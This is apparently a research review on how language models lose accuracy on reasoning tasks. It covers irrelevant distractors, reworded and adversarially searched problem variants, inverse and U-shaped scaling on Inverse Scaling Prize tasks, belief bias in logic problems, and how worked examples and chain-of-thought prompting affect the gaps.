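Extra length therefore lowered the model's accuracy by about one point, and a stray number in a harmless clause lowered it by about five. Most of the 17-point loss came from what the irrelevant sentence seemed to imply. As in the original test, a strong model did better with a real extra step than with an irrelevant sentence.

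They also traced where the error arises inside Llama 3.3 70B, which processes text through 80 layers in turn. They took problems that the model got wrong with an irrelevant sentence but right with a neutral one. At a chosen layer, they replaced the model's internal representation of the first version with that of the second. Up to layer 22, the replacement fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect.

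Other experiments in the study suggest that the model selects its operations between those two layers, before it fills in the numbers. This fits the kiwi answers, in which the sums were correct but one subtraction was unnecessary. Doubling the output of 134 components that counteracted the distraction corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen components.

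### Distractors in other tests

*DAGGER* (2026), a study of arithmetic problems in Bangla, found a similar pattern with five worked examples that included reasoning. Distracting sentences cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Llama 3 8B lost only 3.2 points on another set, probably because it started at 26.4%. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and wrote about five times as much text as the standard models.

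*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions with distractors. As the distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the reasoning got longer. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning in the same way, so the extra text probably came from treating similar material as useful rather than from greater care.

### Smaller models lost more when researchers searched for hard versions

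The GSM-Symbolic templates can produce far more versions of a problem than anyone can test, and a random sample may miss the hardest ones, so Mondorf and colleagues searched for them. They changed only the details that the templates allow, such as names and numbers, and added no irrelevant sentences. Their prompts contained five worked examples with reasoning.

The search needs a way to recognise a hard version. Let h be the average of a model's internal state while it writes an answer, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of h over 200 correct answers to other versions of the same problem. The difficulty score is:

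D = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

D is large when the model's state is far from the state it is usually in when it answers correctly, allowing for how much that state normally varies. Over 15 rounds, the program changed one detail at a time and kept the 16 versions with the highest scores.

Llama 3.2 3B scored 17.6 points lower on the versions found by the search than on the original GSM8K problems. The drop was 11.9 points for Qwen 2.5 32B, 9.0 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 2.3 for Llama 3.1 70B. With random versions, Llama 3.2 3B lost 9.7 points and Qwen 2.5 72B lost 2.2. Larger models in the same family lost less accuracy, but size was not the only factor, since Qwen 2.5 72B lost about four times as many points as the similarly sized Llama 3.1 70B on the versions found by the search.

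The search targets each model's weak points, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to what a user would normally see. Even the most robust model, Llama 3.1 70B, got only 42% right on the hardest 5% of the versions found for it. Llama 3.1 8B got 11% right on its own hardest 5%.

*MathRobust-LV* (2025) reworded mathematics problems and found a similar ranking. In three reasoning models that DeepSeek built from Qwen models, accuracy fell by 9.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.0 at 7 billion and 1.1 at 32 billion. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.7% to 96.9%. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception and gained 2.8 points, from a starting accuracy of 21%.

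### Stable averages can hide changed answers

As with paraphrases, average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless invented words in front of questions from four benchmarks. These words were much less likely to be mistaken for relevant information than a remark about small kiwis. They ran each question 20 times without the padding and 20 times with it to measure accuracy on each question.

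They then calculated two measures from the change in each question's accuracy. Instability is the average size of the change, whether up or down. If one question goes from 100% to 50% and another from 50% to 100%, the average accuracy stays at 75%, but the instability is 50 points. Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the tenth of questions whose accuracy fell most. Accuracy varies between runs even without padding, so Zhang and colleagues estimated how much change this would produce and subtracted it.

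These are the results for five of their eight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy is in percent and the other columns are in points.

| Model | Accuracy without padding | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
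| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy didn't change, but it fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions and rose on others. The affected questions differed from model to model, and the changes in accuracy had an average correlation of zero between models, so ambiguous or faulty questions are unlikely to be the main cause.

More accurate models were not reliably more stable. GPT-5.5 was the most stable model on this benchmark, while GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate but almost twice as unstable. After its final training, Google's Gemma 4 12B improved from 58.5% to 78.5% on MMLU, but its worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 points to 40.7, perhaps partly because it had more correct answers to lose.

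Most of these models ran without reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reason step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. A little reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much more stable, but more reasoning did not always help further. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 made almost no new calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

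## Tasks whose familiar answer is wrong: when larger models did worse outright

On most of the tests so far, stronger models still answered more of the unusual questions correctly, even when they lost more accuracy than weaker ones. But on some tasks, accuracy falls as models get larger or train on more data, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling.

McKenzie and colleagues describe an earlier coding experiment that shows how inverse scaling differs from a larger decline in accuracy. Models had to continue programs, some of which already contained subtle bugs. The gap in correctness between clean and buggy beginnings grew with model size, but larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones even after a buggy beginning.

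### A contest for tasks that larger models get wrong

McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, that produced 11 cases of inverse scaling. Contestants submitted sets of at least 300 questions and results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the questions on other models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. In every winning set, crowd workers agreed with at least 98% of the official answers they checked.

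The contest drew 99 submissions. Eleven won the lowest prize, $5,000, and none won a higher one, partly because many entries did not show that the failure would matter in real use.

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes, based on what the winning tasks have in common:

| Proposed cause | Example | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong memory of the training text | Repeat a sentence exactly, including the typo "prios" | priors | prios |
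| Imitation of human mistakes | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | no | yes |
| An easier task that resembles the real one | A beagle is *not* a type of what: dog or pigeon? | dog | pigeon |
| Correct but misleading worked examples | David takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and wins. Was it the right decision? | yes | no |

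The bet comes after ten worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad one lost. Judging each bet by its outcome would give the right answer in all ten, so a model can learn this wrong rule even though the examples contain no errors.

Contestants were looking for failures, so the contest can't show how common inverse scaling is. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) looked for it in ordinary benchmarks, using 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 problems, or 7.7%. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text, and smaller models again beat their larger counterparts in only a minority of comparisons. In some of those comparisons, the smaller model still won when both models reasoned step by step.

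### A redefined symbol and an altered quotation

In two of the winning tasks, an instruction conflicts with a learned habit. One task uses redefinitions, such as π as 462, and the other uses altered quotations, such as absence making the heart grow "heavy". In both, the model chooses between the answer the prompt asks for and the familiar one ("3" for π, "fonder" for the quotation), so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

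Wei, Kim and colleagues gave the contest's tasks to four sizes of Google's PaLM model in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). On the redefinitions, accuracy fell from 71.5% with one billion parameters to 64.7% with 8 billion, 56.7% with 62 billion and 44.1% with 540 billion. On the quotations, it fell from 54.6% to 33.5% and then 31.0%, but rose to 40.2% with 540 billion.

The scores of the largest model, PaLM 540B, are too far below 50% to come from guessing. With 936 quotations, a model that guessed would usually score within about three points of 50%. PaLM 540B must have chosen the familiar ending in most cases, although the prompt specified which word to use.

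The smallest model's higher scores don't mean that it followed instructions better. It may have done so well on the π question because it had not learned the digits of π, and so had no familiar answer to compete with the 462 in the prompt. In the set that includes the question about John's pet, the correct answer is always "yes", and PaLM 1B scored 100% while PaLM 8B scored 0%. McKenzie and colleagues think scores like these reflect a general leaning towards one answer, which affects the whole set.

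Later models and extra training did not always help. GPT-4 scored below 50% on the quotations, worse than every GPT-3 model. On the task of repeating typos, inverse scaling was stronger in some models trained further to follow instructions or please human raters. That training may have taught them to correct a user's spelling even when the user wants it left alone.

### A larger model and a partial recovery

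Training PaLM 540B took about five times as much computation as training any model in the original contest. When Wei and colleagues included it, they found that accuracy on six of the 11 tasks fell as models grew and then rose again, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Accuracy on one task improved with size throughout, and four tasks still showed inverse scaling. The table gives percent accuracy on the ten tasks scored that way, using the contest's own prompts.

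| Task | 1B | Lower of 8B and 62B | 540B | Wei and colleagues' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a negated question | 43.7 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Alter a quotation | 54.6 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Apply the rule about John's pet | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Round to significant figures, not decimal places | 40.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Judge a bet by its odds | 46.7 | 20.0 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
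| Repeat a typo | 92.6 | 72.8 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Solve algebra after repetitive examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 90.6 | rising |
| Use a redefined symbol | 71.5 | 56.7 | 44.1 | inverse |
| End a repeated pattern unexpectedly | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | inverse |
| Pick the fact that adds new information | 50.4 | 36.0 | 36.7 | inverse |

The term "U-shaped" overstates the recovery. The largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six tasks, the rounding and betting tasks. McKenzie and colleagues object to the label for three of the others, and Wei and colleagues themselves stress that a U shape doesn't mean a task is solved.

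The count also involves some judgement. The eleventh task tests whether a model ignores commands hidden in its input, and it is scored by loss, so lower is better. PaLM's loss rose from 0.3 to 1.8 and then 2.2 as the model grew, but fell to 1.7 at the largest size. Wei and colleagues still class this task as inverse, although they class the altered quotations task, which shows a similar partial recovery, as U-shaped.

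Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task. A small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can complete a famous quotation but can't yet ignore it when told to, so it does worse than guessing. A large model can do both and follows the instruction. This explanation fits the results, but Wei and colleagues call it speculative and did not test it. They argue that measuring the distractor task alone would not show whether the explanation is right, because the ability to do that task may also help with the real one.

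### Separating the example from the reasoning

Wei and colleagues then tried two ways of adding one worked example to the prompt. The first gave each question a different example, drawn at random from the same set. On all four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling, the accuracy curve became U-shaped or flat. PaLM 540B's accuracy on redefinitions rose from 44.1% to 69.1%, about the same as the smaller models'.

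In the second, every question in a task came with the same handwritten example, which included either the answer alone or the answer with reasoning. In the example for redefinitions, the instruction was to treat numbers as text and not to calculate, and the question was to find the first digit of 998+109. The correct answer is 9, but a model that did the sum would get 1,107 and answer 1.

Comparing the two handwritten versions gives a better idea of what the reasoning added. These are PaLM 540B's results, with changes in percentage points:

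| Task | No added example | Change from adding the example | Further change from adding reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated question | 40.0% | +21.7 | +27.3 |
| Altered quotation | 40.2% | +25.7 | +16.6 |
| John's pet | 76.0% | +2.4 | +21.6 |
| Significant figures | 59.9% | +12.9 | −40.3 |
| Bets | 88.3% | −1.6 | +10.4 |
| Typos | 82.7% | +15.6 | −0.2 |
| Algebra | 90.6% | −11.3 | −14.8 |
| Redefined symbol | 44.1% | +21.2 | +6.1 |
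| Repeated pattern | 0.1% | +0.1 | +52.0 |
| New information | 36.7% | +10.8 | +35.9 |

Averaged over the ten tasks, the example added 9.8 points and the reasoning another 11.5, but the results varied widely by task. The example produced most of the gain on redefinitions, while nearly all of the gain on repeated patterns came from the reasoning. Reasoning made performance on the rounding task much worse.

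The choice of example also mattered a lot on the repeated patterns task. PaLM 540B scored 24.4% with random examples, but with the handwritten example and no reasoning it scored 0.2%, and the task still showed inverse scaling. So the finding that one example makes every task U-shaped or flat holds for the random examples but not for the handwritten ones.

With reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with model size on five of the ten tasks, including one that had shown the same pattern without reasoning. On picking new information, accuracy rose from 47.4% for the smallest model to 54.6%, 60.4% and 83.4% for the larger ones. On redefinitions, it rose from 47.8% to 71.4%, but mainly because reasoning lowered the smallest model's accuracy by more than 21 points. Reasoning made little difference to the middle two models and raised the largest model's accuracy by six points.

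Part of that fall may come from the scoring. When a model answered without reasoning, the researchers took whichever option it assigned the higher probability, so even a model that couldn't do the task gave a valid answer. When it reasoned first, it had to write its answer in a set form. PaLM 1B scored only 4.5% on the quotations with reasoning, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

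The handwritten examples were also specific to each task, and the redefinition example contained the same kind of trick as the questions. The experiment therefore includes equivalents of two of the four prompts needed to explain the flight-booking result, the two whose example contains unusual wishes. It has no equivalent of the prompt with an ordinary example and reasoning. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes manual work for every task and that most users don't put worked examples in their prompts.

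### Recent models that reason without being asked

Reasoning models let researchers test the effect of reasoning without adding an example. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine of the contest's tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini and varied how long the models reasoned. Accuracy mostly rose or stayed flat as reasoning got longer. All three models scored above 98% on the question about John's pet, however long they reasoned.

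On the altered quotations, longer reasoning helped o3 and o4-mini, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than with it off. Gema and colleagues compared reasoning lengths, not model sizes, so their results don't show whether larger models are still more prone to these mistakes.

They also wrote new questions that look like famous puzzles but are trivial. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of n people share a birthday, and the model is asked how many rooms there are. The answer is one. The models often wrote that the question resembled the birthday paradox, a probability problem, and tried to solve that instead. In the experiment that set the reasoning length, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse the longer they reasoned.

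Adding irrelevant mathematical puzzles to these questions tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3. Gema and colleagues think the additions made the famous puzzle harder to recognise. This is good evidence that familiarity was causing the errors, because we would normally expect irrelevant material to lower accuracy.

### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Logic problems test the effect of common knowledge more cleanly, because the same form of argument can have believable or unbelievable content. "All cats are dogs, so some cats are dogs" is a valid argument even though its conclusion is false. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on six sets of reasoning problems, including a new one with 1,800 arguments. They instructed the models to reason step by step and to judge only whether the conclusion followed.

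With step-by-step reasoning, average accuracy on valid arguments was 72% when the conclusion fitted common knowledge and 58% when it didn't, leaving a gap of 14 points. Joishy and colleagues then tried a method called Flag & Reason. The model first answers whether the conclusion is factually true, then answers a second prompt in the same conversation about whether it follows from the premises. They report that this halved the gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points.

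Averaging their published results by type of model gives these gaps, in percentage points:

| Models | Step by step | Flag & Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Six large models | 14.1 | 6.2 |
| Three small models | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Two reasoning models | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| All 11 | 13.7 | 7.9 |

The larger model lost less accuracy than the smaller one in two of the three model families compared here. The gap was 15 points for GPT-4o and 23 for GPT-4o mini, and 20 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and 24 for the 7B version. In Llama 3.1, the larger model lost more, with a gap of 11 points for the 70B model and 4 for the 8B. The reasoning models had the smallest average gap to begin with, and Flag & Reason did not reduce it.

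Flag & Reason worked best on a set of classical syllogisms, where GPT-4o's accuracy on valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions rose from 76.1% to 99.8%. On other sets, some of the narrowing of the gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions was overcorrection. On LogicBench, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 42.7% on believable conclusions and rose from 57.9% to 87.6% on unbelievable ones. A gap of under 5 points in favor of believable conclusions became a gap of 45 points in favor of unbelievable ones. The reversed gap counts as negative, so it lowers the average gap in the table even though the model became less consistent.

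Putting both questions into a single prompt gave no improvement. Joishy and colleagues conclude that the model has to state the conflict in a separate step before it can disregard its knowledge. That may be right, but asking a separate, unrelated question first would be a useful control.

The 14-point average also combines very different gaps, including 27 points on the syllogisms and only about 4 on the researchers' new set. The researchers knew which conclusions were believable only in these two sets, and relied on language models to judge this in the other four.

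Looking only at valid arguments also makes the models seem worse than they would on a mixed test. A model that tends to reject conclusions that are false in real life will wrongly reject some valid arguments, but the same tendency will help it reject invalid ones.

The strongest evidence that common knowledge matters comes from a smaller comparison on syllogisms. Joishy and colleagues replaced the nouns with random strings of letters, so that the conclusion could neither match nor contradict common knowledge. Accuracy was highest with believable content, lower with nonsense and lowest with unbelievable content, so familiar knowledge helped or hurt depending on whether it agreed with the logic. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on all three kinds of content but did not change their order.

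### When written reasoning lowered accuracy

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a case where chain-of-thought prompting made results worse. They tested 28 models on conclusions that are reasonable but open to revision. For example, from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", one can infer that Tweety flies, although Tweety might turn out to be a penguin. The models answered yes or no, and the researchers scored their answers against the judgement of experts on this kind of logic.

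Among the models that scored above 75% with direct prompting, an instruction to think step by step lowered accuracy by 11.1 points on average. GPT-4 fell from 93.5% to 80.9% and Claude 3 Sonnet from 91.4% to 75.1%.

The average depends heavily on three models. Yi Chat 34B and two versions of Llama 2 lost between 33 and 42 points each, and without them the average loss is 5.6 points. Of the 18 models in this group, 14 got worse and four improved, including one version of GPT-4o that went from 78.2% to 95.7%. The group was also chosen for high scores with one prompt, which makes lower scores with another more likely. The ten models below 75% gained 9.2 points on average, and all 28 models lost an average of 3.9.

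Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that writing out the reasoning may make models overthink, may reveal that they don't understand this kind of inference, or both. In one question, models were told that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Henry and Frank are hummingbirds, and that Frank doesn't drink nectar, and had to decide whether to conclude that Henry does. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote that Henry probably does, but it answered no because Frank's case left room for doubt. The expected answer was yes, since a revisable inference allows for some doubt.

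Neither explanation has been tested directly, and both come from reading three models' wrong answers. A separate experiment found that models that accepted more of these reasonable inferences were generally worse at recognising that the same conclusions don't follow with certainty. This supports the idea that models confuse reasonable inferences with certain ones, but the models gave one-word answers, so the experiment can't show why written reasoning lowered accuracy.

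An experiment on other tasks gives some support for overthinking. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* tested large models on the 115 problems where small models had beaten them. When the large models had to give short answers, their accuracy rose by 26.3 points and the small models' lead shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. Some of that change may have been regression to the mean, because problems chosen for an unusually large gap tend to show a smaller one on a second test.

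The results on generics may not conflict with those from flight booking. A model has to apply each condition of a flight request strictly, but to answer the question about Tweety it has to accept what is normally true. If written reasoning pushes models towards strict logic, it should help with flight requests and hurt on questions like the one about Tweety.

### Whether habit explains the flight-booking results

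Kohli and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on atypical flight requests to training that favours typical needs. The experiments with quotations, puzzles and syllogisms make this more plausible by showing that familiar content can override an explicit instruction, but they don't show that this happened with flights. PaLM chose famous endings so often that its accuracy fell below chance, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed far above chance on atypical flight requests. Those requests may also have been more complicated than typical ones.

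The habits also differ, because a model can memorise the ending of a famous quotation, but when it chooses among five flights it has only a general preference for cheap and direct ones. It also isn't clear that such habits grow stronger in better models. PaLM's accuracy on most of the contest's tasks recovered at least partly at the largest size, and the large models in Joishy and colleagues' experiment lost no more than the small ones.

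The models' wrong answers could show whether habit was responsible. If a model overlooks a wish for at least two layovers because travellers normally want fewer, non-stop flights should make up a larger share of its wrong answers than on equally complicated requests that don't mention the number of layovers. If complexity is the problem, the share should be similar in both cases.

Another test could use invented words, as the syllogism test did. The flight test could list a number of "zarps" for each flight instead of layovers. Models have no reason to expect travellers to want few zarps, so any difference in accuracy between "at least two zarps" and "at most two zarps" could not come from a learned preference about layovers. If the difference is as large as it was with layovers, the training-bias explanation is probably wrong.

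## Which worked examples help, and whether recent models still need them

The flight-booking prompt combined reasoning with an example containing unusual requests, so either the reasoning or the example could have narrowed the gap. Other researchers have varied the examples while keeping the test the same. Examples with the same kind of oddity as the question usually helped, but they did not recover most of the lost accuracy.

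### An irrelevant fact in the example

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of a worked example that differ by one sentence. In the ordinary version, Elsa has five apples, Anna has two more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The other version adds that Liz has four peaches. The written solution is the same in both, so any difference in accuracy must come from the irrelevant fact.

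The test consisted of variants of 100 arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. For example, a problem about tickets for fairground rides also mentioned how far a neighbour travels to the bus station. Shi and colleagues gave 4,000 of these variants to code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, with three kinds of worked example. One showed step-by-step reasoning, one split the problem into smaller questions first (least-to-most), and one solved it with a short computer program.

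| Type of solution | Clean problems, ordinary example | Distracting problems, ordinary example | Distracting problems, matching example | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 95.0% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 19% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.7% | 19% |
| Program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 62.2% | 27% |

The last column assumes that the matching example doesn't change accuracy on clean problems. Shi and colleagues tested this on two other sets of clean problems and found that switching to the matching example changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +2.7 points. The decreases were smaller than one standard error, so there is no sign that such examples reduce accuracy on clean problems.

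Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information also helped. With the ordinary step-by-step example, this instruction raised accuracy on distracting problems from 72.4% to 77.8%, slightly more than the matching example did. Using both gave only 78.1%, so the matching example may have worked mainly by showing the model that a problem can contain irrelevant facts. With the program prompt, however, the instruction added only 2.3 points, while the matching example added 7.8.

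The worked example did not consistently help more when its irrelevant fact resembled the one in the question. Its irrelevant fact, about Liz's peaches, is close to the topic of the problem, Elsa's apples. With step-by-step reasoning, the example added 7.1 points when the question's irrelevant sentence was also on topic and 2.0 when it was off topic. With least-to-most prompting, it added less for on-topic sentences (2.2 points) than for off-topic ones (4.1 points).

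With only an instruction to think step by step, this model solved 44.0% of the clean problems and 29.0% of the distracting ones. Even an ordinary example more than doubled both figures. The accuracy lost on distracting problems grew from 15.0 points to 22.6, but fell from 34% to 24% as a share of clean accuracy.

Adding more ordinary examples was less useful. Four examples, some with longer solutions, raised accuracy on clean GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. On problems with distracting information that took more than two steps, they lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 69.4%. When the prompt also said to ignore irrelevant information, accuracy on these problems fell from 76.0% to 70.6%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model followed the examples too closely.

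The largest improvement came from having the model solve each problem 20 times and taking the most common answer. With the ordinary step-by-step example unchanged, this raised accuracy on distracting problems to 88.1%.

All these gains depend on one pair of examples and 100 original problems, so their exact size is uncertain. Many of the irrelevant sentences, such as one about somebody's shoe size, were also easier to dismiss than the remark about small kiwis in GSM-NoOp. Matching examples did not help two small models on GSM-NoOp. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training on problems with strong distractors also raised accuracy, even on problems unlike those in the training set.

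### Odd wording in the examples

Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, disturbed the wording of questions in four ways:

- typos, which swapped neighbouring letters in about a tenth of the words
- synonyms, which replaced about a fifth of the nouns and verbs and produced sentences such as "She eats three repasts per day"
- repetition of a sentence
- a shortcut, which gave away the result of the first step

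The first tests used undisturbed worked examples. On GSM8K, synonyms lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 9.7 to 12.2 points, repetition by 4.6 to 6.2, and typos by 3.4 to 4.4. Each range covers prompts with one undisturbed example and a prompt with none, so the example made little difference to the loss.

Next, they put eight worked examples in the prompt and disturbed none, one, two, four or all of them in the same way as the question. Accuracy generally rose with the number of disturbed examples. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K, disturbing all eight instead of none added 3.5 points on average, excluding typos, with gains ranging from 1.1 to 11.4 points. If the average covers six comparisons (three disturbances with two kinds of prompt), the five smaller gains average only 1.9 points, which is about one standard error even on the full test of 1,319 problems.

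The exception was typos, where disturbed examples did not help. Zheng and Saparov suspect that models have already seen plenty of typos in training. If they are right, a matching example helps by showing the model something that training rarely covered, and it might also help with requests from travellers who want more layovers. But they did not test this explanation. They also did not try the disturbed examples on clean questions, so their results show that accuracy rose on disturbed questions but not how much the gap to clean questions narrowed.

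### Altered puzzles and early reasoning models

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected 158 simple puzzles in Chinese, each paired with an altered version. In one puzzle, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The researchers tried several additions to the prompt. Their main results cover nine models, including the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

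These nine models averaged 79.4% on the original puzzles. Their averages on the altered ones were:

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy on altered puzzles |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.1% |
| One other altered puzzle, with its answer | 27.9% |
| The original version of the same puzzle, with its answer | 29.2% |
| An instruction to take the question literally | 32.0% |
| Five other altered puzzles, with their answers | 34.4% |
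| The original version and the instruction | 36.6% |

Giving five altered puzzles as examples recovered 10.3 of the 55.4 points lost, or just under a fifth. Shi and colleagues found a similar recovery with one matching example on a much older model and a different test.

The three reasoning models benefited about as much from five altered puzzles as the other six models did, gaining 10.4 points on average compared with 10.3. But the gains varied from 14.0 points for o1 to 5.2 for DeepSeek-R1.

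As a worked example, one altered puzzle helped less than the original version of the same puzzle, so an example's usefulness depends on more than whether it is unusual in the same way as the request. Including the original may help a model identify what has changed, but it can also lead the model to repeat the old solution. In one puzzle, four people cross a river with a single swimming ring. Someone has to keep bringing the ring back, and the group takes 17 minutes to cross. In the altered version, three of them can swim, so the ring can stay on the far side and everyone can cross in ten minutes. When Yan and colleagues gave o1 the original puzzle and its solution as an example, its answer to the altered version still had someone bring the ring back.

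A more closely matched example seemed to help more on the 32 altered puzzles that have no solution. The nine models recognised that these puzzles had no solution 8.8% of the time. One example of another puzzle without a solution raised the figure to 22.3%, and adding the instruction to read literally raised it to 36.1%. With both, GPT-4.5 went from 13.1% to 58.1%, but DeepSeek-R1 only went from 3.1% to 11.3%. Some of this improvement may come from models answering "no solution" more often even when the puzzle can be solved. Ruling that out would require testing the same prompt on solvable puzzles.

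All the models date from April 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of examples on newer models. The results show that early reasoning models still gained from matching examples, but they don't show whether current models do.

### Rewritten trivia questions

Ghosh, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *ObfusQAte*, rewrote trivia questions in three increasingly wordy ways. For "Who invented the telephone?", the first version asked who gave us the ability to converse across long distances, the second added rival inventors, and the third added irrelevant history. They report that examples improved accuracy by about 2% to 4% and that chain-of-thought prompting improved it by a further 8% to 12%.

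Their tables show a smaller effect for chain of thought. Across all seven models and all question types, examples added 3.5 points on average and chain-of-thought prompting only another 2.6. Splitting the averages by question type shows how little the gap narrowed:

| Prompt | Ordinary questions | Rewritten questions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 70.5% | 33.5% | 37.0 |
| Examples of rewritten questions, answers only | 73.7% | 37.1% | 36.6 |
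| Chain of thought, no examples | 75.6% | 40.0% | 35.6 |

Both prompts raised accuracy on ordinary and rewritten questions by similar amounts, but the models varied a lot. With chain-of-thought prompting, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of question shrank from 46 to 31 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and grew from 34 to 42 for GPT-4o.

The chain-of-thought prompt also told the model to think step by step, remove red herrings and recover the original question, but output only the final answer. The five standard models therefore had little chance to reason in writing, and any gain may come from the advice about red herrings.

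Some of the rewritten questions are also faulty. One version of "What is the capital of Australia?" asks only how the capital compares with two other cities, although the expected answer is still "Canberra". Another asks who wrote *Gentlemen Prefer Blondes* but describes Anita Loos, the correct answer, as a contemporary of the author. Neither worked examples nor reasoning would reliably lead a model to the expected answers to such questions, which may be one reason the gap barely changed.

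The results for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are doubtful too. Ghosh and colleagues tested them on 100 questions, so each score should be a whole percentage, but the table contains figures such as 71.25%. These figures may be averages of repeated runs, though Ghosh and colleagues don't mention any. Without these two models, the three gaps are 37.4, 36.1 and 36.3 points, so the conclusion is the same.

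### What recent models take from examples

The doubts about whether recent models need worked examples come mostly from tests on ordinary problems. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and some also included worked examples with reasoning.

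On GSM8K, the prompt without examples scored higher than the prompt with them once the researchers corrected the scoring program. The program had taken the last number in each response as the answer, even when a different number was in the box. The examples had seemed to help because they mainly taught the models to end with the answer.

With the corrected scoring, eight worked examples generally gave the Qwen2.5 models no advantage over the plain instruction, however the researchers chose them. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference. Higher-quality examples, written by stronger models, occasionally did slightly better than no examples. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still clearly benefited from ordinary worked examples.

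Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore examples, but one of their results doesn't fit this well. Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K with eight examples as without. It got 91 problems wrong both times, another 92 only without examples and another 91 only with them. The examples evidently changed many answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Any change to a prompt can change answers, though, so this effect may not be specific to examples.

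An example that only corrects the format of the answer should help with ordinary and unusual questions about equally. GPT-4 Turbo gained more than twice as many points on atypical flight requests as on regular ones, so format is unlikely to explain its whole improvement. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that on most tests, reasoning improved accuracy by a similar amount with and without examples, but those tests did not separate ordinary from unusual questions.

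Worked examples made reasoning models less accurate on some difficult problems. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters, using examples that closely matched each question and included full reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three examples lowered it by as much as 35. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and three lowered it by 4 to 8.

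The models sometimes copied a method that didn't fit. In one case, certain pairs of neighbours were not allowed in the worked example. The question was about choosing chairs so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides, but the model treated it as though no two chosen chairs could be adjacent. Results improved when a model first compared the two problems, noted which ideas carried over and then solved the question without seeing the example. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% on AIME this way, compared with 34.0% when given no example.

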